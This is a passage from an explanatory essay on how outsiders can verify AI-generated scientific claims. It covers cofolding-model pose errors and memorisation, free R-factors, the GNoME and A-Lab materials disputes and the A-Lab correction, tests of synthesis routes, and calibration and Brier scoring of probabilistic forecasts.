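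Later models still make these mistakes. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models. Across the four, 23.4% of predictions put the ligand too close to the protein, and 16% had the wrong handedness. Anyone with the coordinates can find such errors on an ordinary computer.

Failing a check is strong evidence that a pose is wrong, but passing them all is only weak evidence that it is right. A well-formed ligand placed in the wrong pocket of a protein would pass every check if the pocket had enough room. For this reason, Buttenschoen and colleagues count a prediction as successful only if it passes and is close to the measured pose.

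Developers can also build the checks into the model. Boltz-1x, a version of a model that Škrinjar and colleagues tested, steers its predictions away from clashes and similar faults. It passes many more of the checks than the original but is no better at placing ligands correctly. The physical plausibility of a Boltz-1x pose is therefore weak evidence that the pose is correct.

### The free R-factor

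The more expensive kind of check compares a structure with experimental data. In X-ray crystallography, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, shine X-rays through it and record thousands of spots, called reflections. From any proposed structure, a computer can calculate how strong each reflection should be. The R-factor, which has nothing to do with the cost ratio *R*, measures the disagreement:

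R-factor = Σ|*F*<sub>obs</sub> − *F*<sub>calc</sub>| ÷ Σ*F*<sub>obs</sub>

Here *F*<sub>obs</sub> is the measured amplitude of a reflection and *F*<sub>calc</sub> is the calculated one. If three reflections have measured amplitudes of 100, 60 and 40 and calculated amplitudes of 90, 65 and 45, the absolute differences add up to 20 and the R-factor is 20/200, or 0.10.

Crystallographers refine a structure by adjusting it to fit the data better. *To B or not to B* points out that refinement normally lowers the R-factor by itself, so a low R-factor doesn't show that the structure is right. Similarly, a formula with ten adjustable numbers can pass through any ten points on a graph, even if they are noise, but it will probably miss an eleventh.

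The free R-factor, which Axel Brünger introduced in 1992, tests a structure against data that were not used to refine it. Before refinement, researchers set aside some of the reflections, typically about 2,000 according to *Macromolecular structure determination using X-rays, neutrons and electrons*, and they calculate a separate R-factor from them at the end. An adjustment that brings the structure closer to the real molecule should improve the fit to both sets of reflections. If the ordinary R-factor falls while the free one rises, the researchers may be fitting noise.

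The safeguard depends on keeping the held-out data separate. *PDB_REDO*, which describes a system for re-refining published structures, treats a free R-factor as biased if it is lower than the ordinary one, because a structure should fit the data used to build it at least as well as it fits the held-out data. Many structures from before the mid-1990s have no free R-factor.

Holding out random data doesn't work as well in cryo-electron microscopy, which reconstructs a structure from images of frozen molecules. *Tools for macromolecular model building and refinement into electron cryo-microscopy reconstructions* explains that the measured values can be strongly correlated, so the rest of the data may largely determine the held-out values. One alternative is to divide the data in two and build the structure from only one half.

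When a model predicts a structure before anyone measures it, nobody has fitted the prediction to the diffraction data, so every reflection is a fair test. But the test is not fully independent if the model trained on an earlier structure of the same protein or a close relative.

### AlphaFold predictions against density maps

Crystallographers turn the reflections into an electron density map, which shows where the atoms are, and then build a structure to fit it. They deposit the structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. If a prediction disagrees with a deposited structure, the deposited one could be wrong, so Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold predictions with the maps directly.

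The comparison used 102 maps with free R-factors of 0.30 or better. The maps were calculated with the help of AlphaFold predictions but without the deposited structures, so any bias probably favoured AlphaFold. The average correlation with the maps was 0.56 for the predictions and 0.86 for the deposited structures. Correcting for large-scale bending and for parts of the protein that had shifted relative to each other raised the predictions' average only to 0.67.

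Some disagreement between predicted and measured structures is normal, because a protein's shape varies slightly with its surroundings. To measure this variation, the researchers compared pairs of structures of the same molecule in different crystal forms. The median difference within a pair was 0.6 Å, compared with 1.0 Å between predictions and deposited structures.

The gap was wider for side chains, the parts that distinguish one amino acid from another and often touch a ligand. Among amino acids with moderate to high confidence, 20% of predicted side chains differed substantially from the deposited ones and 7% clearly contradicted the map, compared with 6% and 2% for pairs of crystals. AlphaFold did no better on the amino acids that biologists had singled out in their papers, where 53 of 733 (7%) contradicted the map.

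These figures from 2023 are for AlphaFold predictions that leave out ligands, so they don't measure the accuracy of newer models. A median error of 1.1 Å may hardly matter to someone comparing distantly related proteins whose structures differ by 2 or 3 Å, but it could mislead someone designing a drug.

Predictions can also make measurement easier. X-ray detectors record the strength of each reflection but not its phase, and researchers need both to calculate a map. They can estimate the phases from a known structure if it is similar enough, usually within about 1.5 Å. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that AlphaFold predictions worked for this purpose in 208 of 215 crystals that had originally required extra experiments to find the phases. The final structure still has to fit the data, so a wrong prediction can waste researchers' time without being accepted.

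### From one protein to 200 million

A measured structure can confirm or refute a prediction for one protein under the conditions of the experiment. By 2023, AlphaFold predictions were available for 200 million protein sequences, and researchers will never measure the structures of most of these proteins.

For unmeasured proteins, readers have to rely on error rates like those in the table. This works only if the unmeasured proteins resemble the measured ones. They may not, because researchers choose which proteins to study and many proteins don't form good crystals. For the same reasons, it is hard to get a random sample of proteins like the sample of manuscripts that could be used to estimate the error rate in OpenAI's manuscripts.

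Confidence also varies by species. Terwilliger and colleagues cite very high confidence for 73% of amino acids in the bacterium *E. coli* but only 36% in humans. Many of the low-scoring human regions probably have no fixed shape, so an experiment might not reveal a single structure there either.

### Blind tests

Scientists can test a predictor more fairly by withholding the measured structures. In CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, organisers collect proteins whose measured structures are not yet public. Teams receive the sequences and submit their predictions, and independent assessors compare these with the measurements. Because teams submit only their predictions, CASP can test a closed model. According to *AlphaFold two years on*, the 2020 round provided the first evidence of AlphaFold's accuracy.

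Outsiders have learned less about ligands from blind tests. For CASP16 in 2024, the organisers asked pharmaceutical companies for unreleased protein-ligand complexes. Škrinjar and colleagues think it is hard to draw conclusions about deep-learning models from the results, because there were few targets, the Protein Data Bank already contained very similar complexes, and most of these models did not take part.

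### Do the models remember their training data?

Without a suitable blind test, researchers have tested models on structures published after the training data ends. On one such set, the PoseBusters benchmark, AlphaFold 3 placed 80.5% of ligands within 2 Å of the measured pose, and 93.2% when given the binding pocket, according to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*. But a newly published structure can closely resemble one in the training data. Morehead and Cheng (2024) found that AlphaFold 3 still had trouble with unfamiliar poses.

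Škrinjar and colleagues studied this with the benchmark Runs N' Poses, which contains 2,600 complexes released after September 2021. They measured each complex's similarity to its closest match in the training data by multiplying the share of the pocket that matches by how well the ligand poses overlap. For example, if 80% of the pocket matches and the poses overlap by 50%, the similarity is 40 out of 100.

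All four models became less accurate as similarity fell. They usually found the right pocket, even for unfamiliar complexes, but put the ligand in the wrong pose. The PoseBusters checks did little to reveal this. Among accurate poses, 67% passed for unfamiliar complexes and 72% for familiar ones, a difference within the margin of error.

Boltz-2 was trained on over 25,000 more entries than its predecessor, so more of the test complexes resembled its training data, but its predictions for the rest did not seem to improve. *We Still Haven’t Found What We’re Looking For* reports the same weakness on unfamiliar complexes in two newer models, Pearl and a preview of OpenFold3.

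Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the models largely memorise poses. The correlation alone doesn't prove this, because unfamiliar complexes might be harder to predict for other reasons. However, the pattern held for ligands and pockets of different sizes.

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested the idea by replacing the amino acids that form each binding pocket in the input for 285 known complexes. One version used glycine, the smallest amino acid, to remove the side chains that hold the ligand in place. Another used phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the pocket. A third used amino acids with properties unlike those of the originals. A model that had learned the physics should usually have moved the ligand.

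More than half of the poses that AlphaFold 3 had originally predicted correctly stayed the same, whichever change the researchers made to the pocket. Even among complexes with a confidence score above 80, between 42% and 52% kept the same pose after the change, compared with 78% when the pocket was intact.

One weakness of this test is that nobody measured the altered proteins, so the expected answer comes from physical reasoning. The models also have to put the ligand somewhere, even if it wouldn't bind in reality. That might justify leaving it in an empty pocket, but it is harder to justify leaving it in a pocket full of bulky side chains, where some of the predicted atoms overlapped.

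A model that relies on familiar patterns can still be useful. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* notes that AlphaFold 2's structures were worse than measured ones at reproducing known poses, but searches for new ligands using each gave results similar in number and quality. Laboratory tests of the ligands can therefore show that a predicted structure is useful when a comparison of poses would not.

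### AlphaFold 3 without its code

Masters and colleagues could test AlphaFold 3 this way only because they could run it. Outsiders could not run it when *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024. The paper described the method but did not include the code, and Google DeepMind's web server limited daily predictions and the choice of ligands. Scientists protested in an open letter that they could not properly test or build on the work. *Nature*'s editors defended making an exception to the journal's usual policy on sharing code.

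Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code in November 2024 and made the weights available to academics on request for non-commercial use. With the server alone, outsiders could have compared some predictions with measurements, but it would have been impractical to test thousands of complexes with arbitrary ligands, as Škrinjar and colleagues did.

### Isomorphic Labs' unreleased model

On 10 February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, Google DeepMind's drug-discovery spin-off, announced a more capable system called IsoDDE and kept it private. Isomorphic Labs (2026) claims that IsoDDE more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the least familiar complexes in Runs N' Poses. The company says IsoDDE produced 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions as AlphaFold 3 on 334 complexes of antibodies and their targets. It also claims that IsoDDE predicts ligand binding strength more accurately than physics-based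 methods do.

In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, called Isomorphic's new AI "a major advance" but added that "we know nothing of the details". Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, said the company had no plans to reveal how the system works.

Outsiders can check the benchmarks because the measured structures are public. The least familiar category in the public version of Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* has only 76 complexes, but that is enough to detect a doubling in the success rate. If AlphaFold 3 had placed 19 of the 76 ligands correctly and IsoDDE 38, luck would be an unlikely explanation.

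Confirming IsoDDE's score requires its predicted structures. The original record of Isomorphic Labs' *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026) lists a single PDF and no structure files. Even the PoseBusters checks, which compare a predicted pose with the public structure, can't be run without the pose's coordinates.

Third parties could verify the claims about IsoDDE without running the model. If Isomorphic published its predicted coordinates, anyone could recalculate the scores, and if it entered a blind test, they could also be sure that it hadn't seen the answers. Alex Morehead, one of the researchers who had tested AlphaFold 3 on unfamiliar poses, says in *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not* that third parties do need some way to run the model.

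The examples in the announcement are weaker evidence than a blind test. Isomorphic reports that IsoDDE found a hidden pocket on the protein cereblon from its sequence alone, but other researchers had already found the pocket by experiment. The company chose which examples to present, and readers don't know how many similar attempts failed. The company also made its comparison on CASP16's binding-strength task after the blind test was over.

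Published coordinates would still not show why IsoDDE did well. Its report gives a cutoff date for the training data but doesn't describe their contents. *STORM* (2026), which presents a different method for predicting binding strength, argues that IsoDDE's results therefore cannot be compared with those of other methods, since a better score may only reflect different training data. The same paper leaves out another model, AQAffinity, because its disclosed training data overlap with the test sets. Nobody outside Isomorphic can check IsoDDE's training data for a similar overlap.

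Scientific American reports that Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at Takeda Pharmaceuticals, said Isomorphic might have used private structures from drug companies. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubts that proprietary data were essential, because his own team is making progress with public data.

OpenDDE, released in July 2026 with its code and weights, gives Corso's view some support. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* claims "IsoDDE-level" accuracy with a training-data cutoff of September 2021. But it also reports that a gap to IsoDDE remains, and its direct comparisons on antibodies include only models the team could run.

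A blind test of IsoDDE could establish how accurate it is on new complexes, but not whether those complexes resemble its training data. Outsiders could calculate that similarity, as Škrinjar and colleagues did for the open models, only if they knew which structures Isomorphic used. Without that information, they couldn't rule out that IsoDDE succeeded on new targets because a partner's private collection contained very similar structures.

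## Predicted materials and syntheses tested in the laboratory

An AI model can propose a material that nobody has ever made. To check the proposal, someone has to make the material and then show that the product is what the model predicted.

Many of these proposals are for inorganic crystals, such as the oxides used in batteries. A prediction gives the elements, their proportions and the position of each atom in the crystal's repeating unit.

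### Energy above the convex hull

The first check is to calculate whether a compound's atoms would have less energy as a mixture of other substances, in which case the compound tends to break up. Researchers usually estimate these energies with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate way of calculating how electrons behave.

Suppose elements A and B form a compound, AB, with an energy of −0.60 electronvolts (eV) per atom, counting the energy of each pure element as zero, and a model proposes a new compound, A₃B. The same atoms could also form a mixture, half of them in pure A and half in AB, with an average energy of −0.30 eV per atom. If DFT gives A₃B an energy of −0.25 eV per atom, it lies 0.05 eV above the mixture and would release energy by splitting into A and AB. If DFT gives −0.35 eV, no known mixture has a lower energy.

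The convex hull consists of the straight lines between the lowest points on a graph of energy against the proportion of B. A compound on the hull is stable in this sense, and a compound's energy above the hull measures how far it is from being stable.

The hull depends on which competing phases are known. If someone later found A₂B at −0.50 eV, a mixture of A and A₂B with the overall composition A₃B would average −0.375 eV. A₃B, at −0.35 eV, would then lie 0.025 eV above the hull, although its own energy had not changed.

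Anyone with the published structure and enough computing time can repeat the density functional theory (DFT) stability calculation without the AI model or a laboratory. A pass shows that the compound is more stable than known competing materials according to DFT, but not that it can be made. A compound that fails may still form and last, as diamond does despite having slightly higher energy than graphite.

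### GNoME's 381,000 crystals

Google DeepMind's GNoME uses neural networks to pick promising crystals from a huge number of candidates. Density functional theory (DFT) calculations then check the selected crystals, and the results become training data for the next round. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, report 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystals. When the new structures are also compared with one another, 381,000 remain on the updated convex hull, the set of materials not predicted to decompose into others. The new entries also displaced at least 5,000 materials previously considered stable, and Merchant and colleagues accept that future discoveries could displace GNoME's too.

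"Scaling deep learning for materials discovery" reports two checks on its list of about 381,000 crystals predicted to be stable. In calculations with a more accurate version of density functional theory, 84% of the crystals with two or three elements remained stable, as did about 87% of the four-element crystals tested. Separately, 736 of the structures matched crystals that experimenters had made independently. This is good evidence for those 736, but they make up only 0.2% of the list. They also aren't a random sample, since chemists choose compounds they expect to be able to make, and the databases record their successes but not their failures.

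Some chemists have also used the predictions to guide experiments. Slides by Aykol (2024) of Google DeepMind describe a group that made new four-element chlorides after consulting GNoME's stability estimates.

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, checked parts of the list by hand and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. They drew ten entries at random and found a known crystal with the same basic structure for each. The sample is small, but it implies with 95% confidence that at least about 74% of the list has such a counterpart. The compounds themselves can still be new, because their compositions can differ from those of the known crystals. About 11% of the entries contain radioactive elements such as actinium or plutonium, which makes them impractical for most uses.

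Their most serious objection is to how GNoME positions atoms in compounds such as TbSmSeO₂, where it predicts separate positions for terbium and samarium. The two elements are so similar that in a real crystal they would almost certainly share the same positions at random, which is called compositional disorder. The disordered version would have the same structure as a compound known since 1960.

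DFT favours the ordered version because it calculates energies at absolute zero, where disorder does not lower the free energy. At a temperature *T*, randomly mixing equal numbers of two kinds of atom lowers the free energy by up to *kT* ln 2 per mixed atom, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 °C this is about 0.076 eV. In TbSmSeO₂ two of the five atoms can mix, so the reduction is up to about 0.03 eV per atom, almost three times GNoME's typical error of 0.011 eV. A crystal can therefore pass the hull test with an ordered arrangement that would become disordered at furnace temperatures.

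Cheetham and Seshadri nevertheless find many of GNoME's compositions credible and expect that the list includes some truly new compounds. They do not think it contains any new "materials" yet, because they reserve that word for compounds with a demonstrated use.

### Making and identifying a compound

Chemists often make an oxide by mixing powders that contain the right elements and heating them. For example, a chemist trying to make Mg₃NiO₄ might mix three parts magnesium oxide (MgO) with one part nickel oxide (NiO). The result is another powder, which the chemist then has to identify.

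The usual tool is X-ray diffraction. Layers of atoms a distance *d* apart reflect X-rays of wavelength λ strongly at the angle θ for which λ = 2*d* sin θ. A powder therefore produces peaks at angles that depend on the distances between its layers. The heights of the peaks depend on which atoms are in which positions.

The chemist then refines a proposed structure to fit the pattern, as crystallographers do for proteins. For powders, this is called Rietveld refinement. Here too, a good fit doesn't show that the structure is right, and structures with low symmetry are especially easy to fit because they have more adjustable numbers. Leeman, Liu and colleagues argue in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) that a new compound should fit the data better than any known compounds that the same ingredients could form.

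Chemists can also measure how much of each element the powder contains. The correct composition is necessary but doesn't prove that the compound formed, because an unreacted mixture of three parts MgO and one part NiO has exactly the same overall composition as Mg₃NiO₄. Finally, chemists have to search databases for the compound, since even a correctly identified compound may have been made decades ago.

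### The A-Lab

In November 2023 a team led by Yan Zeng and Gerbrand Ceder at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, with researchers from Google DeepMind, published *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* in *Nature*. Their A-Lab used robots to mix powders, heat them and measure their diffraction patterns, while machine-learning models chose the recipes and interpreted the patterns. According to Chemistry World (2024), the team reported that the laboratory ran 21 experiments a day for 17 days and made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted. People helped to make two more.

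The team chose targets that the Materials Project listed as theoretical, meaning they did not appear in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main collection of known inorganic crystals. An attempt counted as a success if the target made up more than half of the product by weight. This standard is lenient because chemists who claim a new compound normally try to make a nearly pure sample.

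Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, publicly criticised the analysis soon after the paper came out. He then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others on a full reanalysis, the 2024 paper by Leeman and colleagues. They concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

### What outsiders found in the published patterns

Leeman and colleagues worked from the graphs in the paper's supplementary information, without using the A-Lab's models, robots or samples. The graphs showed the measured patterns as green dots, which their software had trouble reading. They therefore traced two other curves, the calculated pattern and its difference from the measured one, and added them to recover the measurements. They then repeated the refinements with the same program the A-Lab had used.

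They acknowledge that the recovered data were worse than the originals and that their own fits could be improved. Even so, they found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 products that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes:

- **Poor fits (18 products).** The calculated pattern often missed strong peaks, so it could not establish what the powder contained.
- **Changed predictions (8).** The refinement used a different structure from the predicted one, usually a disordered version.
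- **No evidence of order (24).** The prediction was an ordered version of a known disordered compound, and nothing in the data showed that the atoms were ordered.
- **Known compounds (3).** Other researchers had already reported the same compound.

A reader can use the A-Lab's published diffraction pattern for Mg₃NiO₄ to check whether the magnesium and nickel are ordered as predicted. In the predicted crystal, alternate layers of atoms contain different amounts of nickel, which produces a peak at about 21.1°. If the two metals are mixed at random, the layers are the same on average and their reflections cancel, so the peak disappears. The A-Lab's pattern has no such peak.

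The size of the repeating unit supports the same conclusion. Its edge is 4.214 Å long in MgO and 4.172 Å in NiO, and in a random mixture of the two it changes roughly in proportion to the composition. The A-Lab's product had an edge of 4.203 Å, about a quarter of the way from MgO to NiO. A random mixture with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom, a kind of mixture chemists have studied for years, would be expected to have an edge of about that length.

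In other cases, the X-ray patterns could not show whether a product was ordered or disordered. Five of the products were lead-antimony oxides related to the pigment Naples yellow. In three of them, the metal that replaces some of the antimony scatters X-rays almost exactly as antimony does, so the ordered and disordered versions would produce nearly the same pattern. For another product, MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, order would produce a peak at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's measurements started at 10°. In these cases, the reanalysis shows that the team hadn't proved its claim, but not that the claim was false.

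Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had made at most three of its 58 targets as predicted, and others had already reported all three.

Searching for known compounds requires even less equipment. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* (Widdowson and Kurlin, 2025) describes each crystal by the distances from its atoms to their nearest neighbours. These distances are the same whichever repeating unit is used to describe the crystal, so the method can find duplicates even when their database entries look different. Searching both the ICSD and the Materials Project for all 43 A-Lab products took under 40 seconds on a desktop computer.

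Widdowson and Kurlin found that other researchers had already made eight of the 43 compounds and reported them between 1964 and 2011. The A-Lab team counted a compound as new if it was not in the ICSD, so they would have missed most of these reports, which were in other collections. The critics had also missed some earlier records. Leeman and colleagues traced Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂ to a 2022 report, but Widdowson and Kurlin found one from 1964.

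### The reply and the correction

Ceder replied to Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023. He presented additional data to support the claimed compounds but conceded that a person could do "a higher-quality refinement". He said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, not what the best human could do. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, the new evidence indicated that the samples contained the right ingredients. That does not answer the main objection, since the ordered and disordered versions of a compound have the same ingredients.

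*Nature* published a correction in 2026, more than two years after the original paper. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They refitted the patterns by hand and, after peer review, confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes. The other four were inconclusive.

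*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), the corrected version, no longer has "novel" in its title. Under its definition, a synthesis is successful if the product is an ordered or partially disordered version of the target. This explains part of the gap between the 36 successes and Leeman and colleagues' three. A product like the mixed magnesium-nickel oxide can count as a success under this definition, but Leeman and colleagues count it as a different, already known compound.

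The two sides also disagree about the data. Szymanski and colleagues say they could fit the pattern for each of the 36 satisfactorily only by including the target, whereas Leeman and colleagues explain many of the same patterns with known compounds. Other crystallographers can test these explanations against each other without access to the A-Lab. The claim that attracted the most attention was that the A-Lab had discovered 41 new materials, and the critics were right that it had not.

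### MatterGen's test compound

A similar dispute arose over MatterGen, a Microsoft model that generates crystal structures with properties the user asks for. In 2025 its developers reported that a laboratory had made TaCr₂O₆, one of the materials the model proposed. They acknowledged that tantalum and chromium shared positions in the sample, although they had separate positions in the predicted structure. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued in a preprint that the product was a disordered oxide already known to chemists and included in MatterGen's training data.

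If he is right, measurements on the sample can still test whether MatterGen predicted its properties correctly, but they can't show that the model can find new materials. Showing that TaCr₂O₆ is distinct from the known oxide would require evidence that the two metals occupy separate positions.

### Testing a synthesis route

An AI model may propose both a compound and a route for making it, which specifies the ingredients and how to treat them.

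Some synthesis routes can be ruled out without an experiment. The ingredients must supply the right atoms, as 3MgO + NiO does for Mg₃NiO₄, and the reaction should release energy. Even then, the reaction can stall at intermediate products if too little energy is left for the remaining steps. In one of the A-Lab's routes to CaFe₂P₂O₉, the intermediates had only 0.008 eV per atom left to release. A route through a different intermediate had 0.077 eV per atom left, and its yield was about 70% higher.

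These checks take only a calculation or a literature search, but passing them is weak evidence that a route works. The A-Lab tried 353 recipes, all from models trained on published syntheses or from an algorithm that used calculated energies, and only 30% produced their targets. The team also found no clear link between a target's calculated stability and whether the laboratory made it.

The stronger check is to follow the recipe and identify the product. If the identification is right, one success proves that the route can work. A failure proves much less, because a route that can work may still fail on a given attempt.

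Six of the A-Lab's targets did not form at all with the first recipes but did form with later ones. Of the 17 targets that the robots never made, 11 involved reactions that were too slow. The A-Lab held its samples at high temperature for only four hours and could not regrind them between heatings, which chemists often do. By the team's count, two more targets, including the disputed Mg₃NiO₄, formed when people reground the failed samples and heated them to higher temperatures. For another target, CaCr₂P₂O₉, every attempt failed because an ingredient evaporated before it could react.

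Suppose a chemist thinks a route has a 50% chance of being workable, and that a workable route succeeds in 40% of attempts. After one failure, the probability that the route is workable is (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5), or 37.5%. Five independent failures would reduce it to about 7%. But five attempts in the same furnace at the same unsuitable temperature are not independent, so the chemist may learn little more from them than from one.

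How much a failure counts also depends on how precise the claim is. If the claim is only that two powders react to form a compound, the model's developer can always blame a failure on the temperature or the grinding. A few careful attempts that failed in different laboratories would be strong evidence against a claim that specified the temperature, the heating time and the expected yield.

### Cheap compared with searching

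A laboratory test can be cheap compared with finding a working compound by experiment, but expensive compared with generating a candidate with a model. Suppose a test costs $1,000 and one in every 100 compounds that chemists would try without a model works. Finding a working compound by experiment then costs $100,000 on average, while checking one that someone else has proposed costs $1,000, so *R* is 100. But if a model can propose a candidate for $1, *R* for that candidate is only 0.001. Laboratories can easily check a few of the best proposals, but they can't test candidates as fast as models produce them.

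The A-Lab tried to make 57 target materials in 17 days. At that rate, testing GNoME's 381,000 crystals would take it more than 300 years. A review, *From prediction to realization*, contrasts the millions of stable structures that AI has identified with the several hundred that researchers had made by the time of publication.

The test is also cheap only for people who already have furnaces, an X-ray diffractometer and someone who can interpret the patterns. Others can check a claim only if a laboratory publishes its data. Leeman and colleagues learned a lot from graphs, but the original data files would have saved them from tracing the graphs and given them better measurements. Readers still have to trust that a published pattern came from the sample described, and confirming that requires a second laboratory to make the compound again.

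## Probabilities scored against outcomes

AI models often output conclusions as probabilities, and a single outcome can refute a forecast only if its probability was 0% or 100%. If a model gives a drug candidate a 70% chance of passing its next trial and the candidate fails, the forecast isn't refuted, because it also implied a 30% chance of failure.

A single outcome still provides some evidence. Suppose a rival model had given the candidate a 20% chance of passing, and so an 80% chance of failing, compared with the first model's 30% chance of failing. The failure then favours the rival by 80 to 30, or about 2.7 to 1. That is far too little to settle which model is better, so checkers have to collect many forecasts and their outcomes, which they can do without access to either model.

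### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability they state. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) describes a score for this. The checker groups the forecasts by stated probability, squares the gap between each group's stated probability and its observed frequency, and averages the squares over all forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives 60 events a 70% chance and 40 events a 20% chance, and 36 of the first group and 8 of the second happen. The observed frequencies are 60% and 20%, so the score is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0² = 0.006.

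People can be much worse than this. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on pundits' ten-year forecasts between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave rosy scenarios a 65% chance, but these happened 15% of the time. Pessimists gave bleak scenarios a 70% chance, and these happened 12% of the time.

Calibrated forecasts can also be useless. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who says 90% before each rainy day and 10% before each dry day is not calibrated, but tells people much more about whether to take an umbrella.

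### A score that rewards honesty

The Brier score takes both qualities into account. For a single forecast *p* it is (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The checker averages this over all forecasts, and a lower average is better. In the rain example, always saying 50% scores 0.25, while alternating between 10% and 90% scores 0.01.

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but reports *p*. The score they should expect is

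*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The reported probability affects only the term (*p* − *q*)², which is zero when *p* = *q*, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. Someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.25 for reporting 90%.

Using the distance between *p* and *o* as the penalty would not be proper, because the same person would expect a penalty of 0.42 for honestly reporting 70% and only 0.30 for claiming to be certain. The logarithmic score, another common rule, is proper. Its penalty is −log of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, which is infinite if they gave it a probability of zero.

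The term *q*(1 − *q*) depends on how unpredictable the events are, so comparing Brier scores from different sets of questions is misleading. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports a score of 0.227 for Claude Opus 4.5 on 300 prediction-market questions and says that superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, typically score 0.15 to 0.20 on similar ones. But *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, gives superforecasters a score of 0.081 on the benchmark ForecastBench. The superforecaster scores probably differ more because of the questions and the scoring adjustments than because of skill.

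### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose a model gives 70% to each of 120 independent events, and a checker suspects that the true rate is 80%. On average, 84 events would happen at a 70% rate and 96 at an 80% rate. The checker could reject the model's figure if at least 93 events happen. The chance of that is less than 5% if the true rate is 70% and about 80% if it is 80%, so the checker would still miss the error about one time in five. Distinguishing 70% from 75% with the same reliability would take about 500 events.

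These numbers apply only if the outcomes are independent. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.1, 120 outcomes give about as precise an estimate of the average rate as nine independent ones.

Errors in forecasts of AI progress may be correlated. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Clay Institute's prize problems that year. It adds that they had underestimated AI progress every year. Some experts treat these underestimates as a single large error, since AI capabilities tend to advance together, while others suspect that the usual forecasting methods work badly for AI. If the errors are correlated, counting them as independent would overstate the case against the forecasters.

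Probabilities of rare events take even more data to check. If an event has a true risk of 1 in 100 per year, the chance of seeing none in *n* case-years is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to about 5% at *n* = 298. It therefore takes about 300 case-years, such as 30 dams watched for ten years each, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one event. After 100 case-years there is still a 37% chance of having seen none, so a model that had put the risk at 1 in 1,000 could easily look right.

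### Distant and one-off events

Some forecasts don't belong to a long series of similar cases. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a system from the company FutureSearch took five minutes to estimate a 7% chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Scoring this forecast takes only one subtraction, but nobody can do it for about 14 years. The system's output included the caveat that the country has no routine population-wide surveillance of colds, so the outcome may remain unclear even in 2040.

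Checkers can look at the same forecaster's short-term record instead. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term risks to humanity. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores them on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well. This is weak evidence about whose long-term estimates are better, because skill at three-year questions may not carry over to longer-term ones.

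Researchers can avoid waiting for outcomes by asking a model about past events, but the answers may already be in its training data. *AI forecasting in 2026* explains that search tools can also return articles written after the event, and cites a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers ask models to answer as if the outcome were unknown. Outsiders can't inspect a closed model's training data, so they should give much more weight to forecasts that the developer published before the outcome was known.

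### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

A long record of calibrated forecasts need not show that the forecaster knows anything. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that someone who knows nothing about the weather can make daily forecasts that are almost certain to become calibrated, whatever the weather does.

The forecaster has to choose some forecasts at random. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra imagine a game against Nature, who controls the weather. If the forecaster's method involves no chance, Nature can work out each forecast in advance and make it rain only when the forecast is below 50%, so the forecasts will never match how often it rains. If the forecaster randomises, Nature may know the method but can't know which forecast it will produce.

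The later survey gives a short proof that a suitable random method exists:

1. Fix the number of days and allow only a limited set of forecasts, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. The forecaster wants a low calibration score, and Nature wants a high one.
2. Suppose Nature has to announce its strategy first, including the odds of any random choices but not their results. The forecaster can then calculate the chance of rain each day, given the weather so far, and round it to the nearest allowed forecast. Over enough days, these forecasts will be close to calibrated.
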